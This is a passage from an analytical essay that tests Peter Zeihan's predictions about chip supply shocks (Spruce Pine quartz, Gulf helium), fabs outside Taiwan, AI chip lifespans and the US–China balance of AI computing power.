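Zeihan also believes deglobalisation or ageing could remove a whole country from the chip supply chain, and that losing any significant one would end high-end chipmaking. He usually names Germany as his greatest worry. No recent shock has been that large, but two smaller ones give some idea of how much slack the industry has.

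### Quartz and helium

The first came from Hurricane Helene. In September 2024, shortly before the storm, Zeihan said that the silicon for chips comes from North Carolina. In fact, the town of Spruce Pine there produces very pure quartz for crucibles, the bowls in which companies melt silicon. Zeihan (2024) explained this correctly in October and said the town supplies 70 to 90 per cent of the world's crucible quartz. Its two producers, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, had shut down as the storm approached, with no known reopening date, according to the Associated Press's *North Carolina town that produces quartz needed for tech products is devastated* (2024).

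Zeihan warned that it would take one to two months to learn whether the mines had suffered lasting damage. Most customers had about three months of reserves, he said, and if quartz supplies didn't recover, the industry might make only a third of the chips it had planned. His commentary, *How a Small Town in NC Could Disrupt Global Semiconductor Production*, appeared on 16 October, six days after Sibelco announced that it was producing and shipping again. The storm had done only minor damage to Sibelco's plants and none to its finished stock, according to the company's *Progress with Spruce Pine Recovery Activities*. Hutcheson, in *Chip Wars*, a newsletter from the research firm TechInsights, called the effect on chip markets "virtually non-existent".

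TechInsights' *Hurricane Helene and the Great Quartz Shortage Threat* credits the vigilance of the industry's supply-chain managers for avoiding a shortage. Luck probably mattered more, because the stoppage lasted about two weeks and customers hardly needed their reserves. It didn't show what would happen if the quartz were unavailable for a year.

The Iran war was a harder test because it threatened the supply of helium, which fabs use to cool EUV machines and etch wafers. Much of the world's helium comes from Qatar, which ships it through the Strait of Hormuz. Zafar (2026) reports in *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June* that Intel's chief executive called helium an overlooked bottleneck in June 2026. In November, Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reported that about 30 per cent of world supply had been lost since the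 war began.

Taiwan was more exposed than any other major buyer. In 2025 it got nearly 88 per cent of its imported rare gases, which include helium, from Qatar, up from 46 per cent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). On 10 July, China temporarily banned helium exports. Hsiao took this as a sign that Beijing expected the shortage to last (2026, *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*).

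Taiwan's fabs kept running, though it is unclear whether the shortage reduced their output, or by how much. Stored helium can explain only the first few weeks, because liquid helium slowly boils away. New suppliers probably explain most of the rest. By mid-July the United States had become the leading source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Chipmakers can also outbid most other users, since helium is a tiny part of the cost of an advanced chip.

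Zeihan drew the opposite lesson, saying in August in Zeihan on Geopolitics' *Is This the End of U.S. Biofuels?* (2026) that the war had revealed "just how vulnerable global supply chains were", including those for semiconductors. Some evidence supports him. China's export ban is the kind of hoarding he expects as trade breaks down, and *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) points out that Asian chipmakers again depend heavily on one country. But when Taiwan lost its main supplier of helium, which has no good substitute, it found another within months.

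Natural gas was a similar problem. Taiwan had been buying about a third of its liquefied gas from Qatar, and its stocks were too small to cover the gap for months. It had to buy from other exporters or burn more coal. A Chinese blockade would cut off those alternatives too, so Taiwan's success in replacing Gulf supplies is little evidence that it could withstand one.

### Factories outside Taiwan

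If Taiwan's fabs stopped, most of the remaining advanced capacity would be in the United States and South Korea. Zeihan at first underrated the American capacity. In September 2024 he said TSMC's Phoenix plant was "making no progress" because the company was stalling and withholding blueprints. He also said TSMC had flattered Trump with a promise of chips below 3 nanometres. In fact, TSMC announced a 5-nanometre plant in 2020 and planned to open it in 2024. By the time Zeihan spoke, it was making trial chips there at 4 nanometres. He also said TSMC had dropped a plan for a plant in Wisconsin, but that plan belonged to Foxconn, a different Taiwanese company. Foxconn promised a $10 billion factory for display screens in 2017 and built something much smaller.

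Others shared Zeihan's doubts about TSMC's Phoenix plant. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, traces some of the scepticism to WaferTech, an earlier American fab that TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, recalled having trouble with costs, people and culture. But Fortune (2024) reported in October that the share of usable chips in Phoenix was about 4 percentage points higher than at similar plants in Taiwan. Zeihan soon conceded that the project was going "a little better than I thought". He explained that EUV machines need little manual adjustment, so the higher cost of American workers matters less than it did with DUV.

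Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis suspects "some statistical fiddle" in the yield figure but still considers it a good sign, according to an article reposted by Awesome Capital (2026). The plant has since made its first profit, and its customers include Apple, Nvidia and AMD, according to Borecraft's *TSMC’s Arizona fab is finally profitable after $1.25B in losses* (2026). Zeihan had said "God knows" when the later plants would open. TSMC has finished building the second, which should start production in the second half of 2027, and began work on a third in April 2025.

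TSMC's Arizona site could still replace only a small part of its production in Taiwan. The site's one working fab is two generations behind TSMC's best fabs, which make 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan. In 2023, Paul Triolo of CSIS expected Arizona to provide a "small, single-digit percentage" of the company's capacity. TSMC has since added $100 billion to its plans and says about 30 per cent of its most advanced capacity will eventually be in Arizona, but Phelix Lee of the asset manager Morningstar regards the extra money as aspirational.

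Zeihan makes a better point about packaging. He says Phoenix sends much of its output back to Taiwan for the later stages because the area has too few companies and workers to do them. He would put a complete American chip industry in the Midwest, which has more than 40 million people and many workers with industrial skills. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a large plant in Arizona but does not expect to start production until 2028. Until then, a war could leave Phoenix with finished wafers and too few places to turn them into AI processors.

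Zeihan thinks Intel may outlast TSMC, because it does more of the work itself and has its main fabs in the United States. He was right to doubt Intel's timetable for its new Ohio fab. In September 2024 he said the fab would take at least two years, and more realistically four, to produce its first wafers. Intel has since delayed the opening to 2030 or 2031, later than even his four-year estimate. But he paid too little attention to Arizona, where Intel started volume production in 2025 on 18A, a process roughly comparable to TSMC's 2- and 3-nanometre nodes. Intel also has advanced packaging in New Mexico.

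But Intel could not simply take over TSMC's orders. A chip's design depends on its manufacturer's process, so TSMC's customers would first have to redo much of their design work. Intel also used its 18A process mainly for its own processors at first.

Samsung has the same problem with designs made for TSMC. Zeihan calls it a distant second and says it picked up its fabs in a merger, but Samsung has been building its own for decades. It has struggled to match TSMC's yields. It makes 2- and 3-nanometre chips in South Korea, where a regional war might interrupt production. It is also investing in a plant in Taylor, Texas, where it plans to make 2-nanometre chips for Tesla under a $16.5 billion contract signed in 2025.

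These companies could not replace Taiwan for years, but losing Taiwan alone would not end high-end chip production. In 2025 Zeihan said the world's capacity to make these chips would go to "probably zero". For that to happen, ASML or several of the other suppliers that Intel, Samsung and TSMC share would have to fail too.

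## What the loss would mean for AI and for the United States and China

Zeihan expects AI to go backwards if the world can no longer make advanced chips, because the processors already in data centres would wear out and nobody could replace them. The evidence on how long chips last suggests a slower decline than he describes. He also expects the United States to come through the loss better than China, but that prediction depends on China collapsing.

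### Why Zeihan expects AI to shrink

In the 2025 video *The AI race has been all the rage*, Zeihan estimates that GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, took up about ten terabytes and that its successor, GPT-5, takes up two or three times that, still small enough to carry on portable drives. If the files leaked, he says, almost anyone could use them. But answering requests from millions of people takes the largest data centres ever built, so the supply of processors limits AI.

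Zeihan says a processor in a data centre typically lasts three to six years. Once deglobalisation stopped production, governments and companies would scramble for the chips that still worked. AI would go from something people have on their phones to something only "the handful of entities" with their own data centres could use. The industry took 60 years to learn to make these chips, so he doubts it could recover quickly. He expects this decline to begin within a decade.

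In August 2026, Zeihan said on The Jordan Harbinger Show that rebuilding the supply chain would take 20 to 30 years, up from his estimate of 15 to 20 the year before. He was fairly positive about AI itself, which he called very good at designing more efficient products and processes. He thinks the United States will need that help "as long as it lasts".

### How fast the chips would run out

The speed of the decline depends on how long chips last and how new they are when production stops. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Suppose sales had always grown at that rate and then stopped overnight, and that every chip worked perfectly until it reached a fixed age of $L$ years. The share of computing power left after $t$ years would be

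$$\frac{1-2.5^{-(L-t)}}{1-2.5^{-L}}$$

At this rate of growth, chips less than a year old provide about 60 per cent of all computing power, so most of the loss comes late and all at once. The last column of the table uses a steady failure rate of 9 per cent a year instead of a fixed lifespan. SpaceDaily takes that figure from a study of Meta's Llama AI model.

| Years after sales stop | Three-year life | Six-year life | 9% fail each year |
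|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 91% |
| 2 | 64% | 98% | 83% |
| 3 | 0% | 94% | 75% |
| 5 | 0% | 60% | 62% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 57% |

If chips last three years, the low end of Zeihan's range, AI would be gone almost before anyone could respond, but if they last six, the world would still have most of its computing power five years later.

Much of the evidence that AI chips last about three years concerns how fast they lose value. The investor Michael Burry puts an AI chip's realistic life at two or three years, and Tully (2026), in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech’s AI arms race*, reports a similar view from the investment firm Research Affiliates. They argue that new chips do so much more work that the old ones quickly lose their value. Companies assume longer lives in their accounts. Constellation Research's *AWS CEO Garman on hardware ambitions, Trainium demand, AI and jobs* gives five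 years for Amazon and about six for some rivals. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) questions such figures but also gives Nvidia's reply that owners resell older chips for less demanding work. Experts quoted in CNN's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) expect a chip to spend 18 months to three years training large models, then several years in lighter use.

But a chip becomes obsolete only when somebody can buy a better one. If the fabs stopped, owners would have good reason to keep their old chips running. Even a shortage can make old chips worth keeping. Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, said in March 2026 that an H100, the Nvidia chip that dominated AI in 2023, was worth more than it had been three years earlier. Some AI companies were paying up to $2.40 an hour to rent one, although buying and running it cost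 about $1.40 an hour over five years. New chips were scarce, and better models had made each old one more useful.

It is harder to establish how long the hardware physically survives, because large AI data centres are so new. The best long record comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran 18,688 graphics processors (GPUs, the type of chip most AI uses) from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses that record to derive an average life of 2.8 years, which would leave about 40 per cent of chips working after three years. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke looks instead at the best-cooled part of the machine, where more than 95 per cent of the GPUs survived three years and most were still working after six. Many of Titan's early GPUs failed unexpectedly and their replacements lasted longer, so the lower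 figure probably reflects faulty hardware more than normal wear.

More recent evidence also favours the longer estimate. Google says it has eight-year-old AI chips in constant use, and the head of Amazon's cloud business claimed in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia launched in 2020. Both companies benefit from making their hardware sound durable. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) analysed two and a half years of errors on newer Nvidia chips and projected that large systems would need 5 to 20 per cent spare capacity to cover failures. That is expensive, but far less severe than losing the whole fleet in three years.

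Three to six years is a fair estimate of how long a chip stays competitive, but it would probably keep working for longer. Operators could extend its life by running it more gently and taking parts from dead servers. They would also have to maintain memory, network equipment and power supplies, some of which depend on the same East Asian suppliers.

### What older chips and better software could preserve

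The 3-nanometre threshold Zeihan gave for AI chips in 2025 excluded every AI chip Nvidia was selling at the time. The A100 is a 7-nanometre chip, and TSMC makes the H100 and the later Blackwell chips on closely related 4- and 5-nanometre processes. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, one of the Blackwell chips brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue by January 2026. Nvidia's first 3-nanometre AI chip, Rubin, had no recorded sales by the end of July. Zeihan's later limit of 4 nanometres fits Nvidia's products much better.

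The correction matters because the United States can already make current AI processors, though not yet in large numbers, and it still needs Taiwan's help to package them. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that TSMC had made the first Blackwell wafer in Arizona.

If EUV production stopped everywhere but DUV survived, as Zeihan expects for many simpler chips, manufacturers could go back to 7 nanometres. Patel thinks they might do so if demand were high enough, but he warns that the loss would be larger than a comparison of calculating speeds suggests. Large models run on many chips at once. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spread one of its models over 160 GPUs. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second or more inside a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and about a tenth of that between racks. An older chip holds less of the model, so more of the data has to move between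 chips and racks, which is slower.

Patel's own example is less discouraging than he suggests. He says Blackwell can run some models about 20 times as fast as the previous generation, although both use the same node. Nearly all of that gain must come from better design, memory and networking, and he accepts that engineers could reproduce some of it in a new 7-nanometre chip.

Software could make up for even more. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of that fall, and such gains can't continue for ever. But even if better software only doubled each chip's output every year, and 9 per cent of chips failed annually, the surviving chips would do about 20 times as much work after five years as the whole fleet did on the day sales stopped.

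The loss would affect the most advanced models more. The computing power used to train them has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that growth couldn't continue with a shrinking stock of chips. Finding better algorithms also takes a lot of computing power, so software gains would slow too. Progress might become much slower, but for at least the first five years people would probably still have better AI than when the factories closed.

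Zeihan has a better case that a handful of owners would control AI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. But most of them make money by renting it out, and a shortage would give them a reason to raise prices rather than stop selling. Free chatbots might disappear while paying customers kept their access. People could also run smaller models on their own machines, and Fortune (2025) describes networks that pool idle processors in homes, offices and universities. The outcome Zeihan describes becomes more likely if governments seize the data centres.

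### AI in war

In 2025 Zeihan said AI in war was "probably going to be a problem for the 2050s". He explained that cruise missiles and smart bombs work well with 20-year-old chips, but anything that has to make decisions would be "off the table" once production stopped. The date follows from his other estimates, since advanced chips would return around 2050 if production ended in the early 2030s and rebuilding took 15 to 20 years. The forecast is surprising because governments would probably want surviving chips for their armed forces.

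This leaves out the AI that armies run in data centres to analyse intelligence or plan operations. If only a few governments and companies still had working AI, these would be among its most likely uses.

Cheap drones have also made the forecast out of date. In early 2026 Zeihan called drones that make their own decisions "incredibly rare", but in August he told Harbinger that Ukraine was firing hundreds a day. An operator loads a rough map, some silhouettes and a ranked list of targets, such as a refinery column, then a fuel truck, then a power station. The drone looks for the first target, then works down the list. It needs no radio link, so the enemy can't jam it.

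Zeihan doesn't count the new drones as AI. He says true AI drones don't exist, because high-end chips cope badly with heat, dust and vibration. But these drones do make decisions, which he had said older chips could not support. They use chips of about 15 to 28 nanometres, and he expects manufacturers to keep improving them even as globalisation breaks down.

### Whether China or the United States would lose more

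Zeihan thinks China would lose far more than the United States. In November 2024 he said that without EUV machines, China could get high-end chips only by hijacking other people's shipments. After a war it would lose its oil and, in his view, fall apart. The United States would keep Intel and most of the world's chip design.

Zeihan thinks Americans would have a hard time but would cope. About 80 to 85 per cent of technology manufacturing is centred on Asia, he says, and a phone with one part missing is "a really expensive paperweight". In the 2026 video *Attacks on Russian Data Centers*, he said that if every American data centre vanished, people would go back to faxes and landlines, and would be angry but able to function. He also expects retiring baby boomers to leave American technology companies short of capital. That has not happened in AI so far; Patel's firm forecast that Amazon,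 Google, Meta and Microsoft would together invest about $600 billion in 2026.

To keep China behind, the United States has since October 2022 restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the equipment to make them. The Netherlands and Japan have also limited sales of their own chipmaking machines. Some chips still get past the controls. TSMC's chips turned up in a Huawei product in 2024, and smugglers sell Nvidia's. Washington has also wavered, and in December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China its H200, a stronger version of the H100, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Beijing has pressed its technology companies to buy Chinese chips instead.

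China can make AI chips, but not many. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to produce about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs, its leading AI chip, in 2026. Each has roughly four fifths of the computing power of an H100, so a full year's output would equal a little under half a million H100s. The world already had the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s in January 2026.

Chinese production is not independent yet either. Patel says all of China's 7-nanometre capacity uses ASML's DUV machines, which supports Zeihan's point about foreign tools. But Patel expects China to make DUV machines entirely on its own by 2030, and to have working EUV machines by then too, though not in quantity. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the government wanted its EUV prototype to produce working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. If these forecasts are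 right, a long interruption would give China time to catch up.

China's AI developers are less far behind than its chipmakers. DeepSeek and others publish open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. Patel said in March 2026 that Chinese models had recently been as competitive as ever, though the newest American models had pulled ahead and he expected the gap in computing power to widen their lead. American Affairs, a policy journal, describes increasingly close ties between these developers and Chinese chip designers such as Huawei and Cambricon. Those ties would help China if everyone had to make do with weaker hardware. But open models would also help Americans, so China's advantage would lie in its experience building them.

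Patel's view of Taiwan is almost the opposite of Zeihan's. He argues that if the island's fabs were gone, China would have a more self-contained chip industry than the rest of the world. American AI depends on TSMC, while China has already lost access to the company's best chips, so China could gain from the loss of the fabs without capturing them. *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* (Kumar, 2026) mentions reports that ASML can disable its EUV machines remotely, but a disabled fab would hurt American companies as much as a captured one.

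Patel expects the world to be adding hundreds of gigawatts of AI computing capacity a year by the end of the decade. Without Taiwan, he thinks Intel and Samsung could supply only 10 to 20 gigawatts a year. He calls that "nothing", but the world's entire stock of AI chips used little more than 10 gigawatts in January 2026. If Intel and Samsung could produce that much, the United States and its allies would still add far more each year than Huawei planned to make in 2026, so losing Taiwan alone would shrink the American lead but not necessarily end it.

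Losing Taiwan's fabs should also hurt the United States less as TSMC expands in America. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, cites a report that the company is spending $250 billion on ten American plants. He welcomes the plants but worries that the partnership could draw the United States into a war, and he argues that protecting TSMC's fabs in Taiwan is no reason to fight one.

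Zeihan, though, predicts that EUV production will end everywhere, including at Intel and Samsung. The United States would then have a large stock of ageing chips, while China might still be making new ones at 7 nanometres. The five big American companies owned the equivalent of about 11 million H100s at the start of 2026. At Huawei's planned rate for that year, China would need more than 20 years to match them. If it doubled its output every year, it would need about five years, plus the time needed to match the chips Americans have bought since. Zeihan thinks rebuilding the EUV supply chain would take 20 to 30 years. That is long enough for China to overtake the United States, unless China collapses first or cannot keep its DUV machines running.
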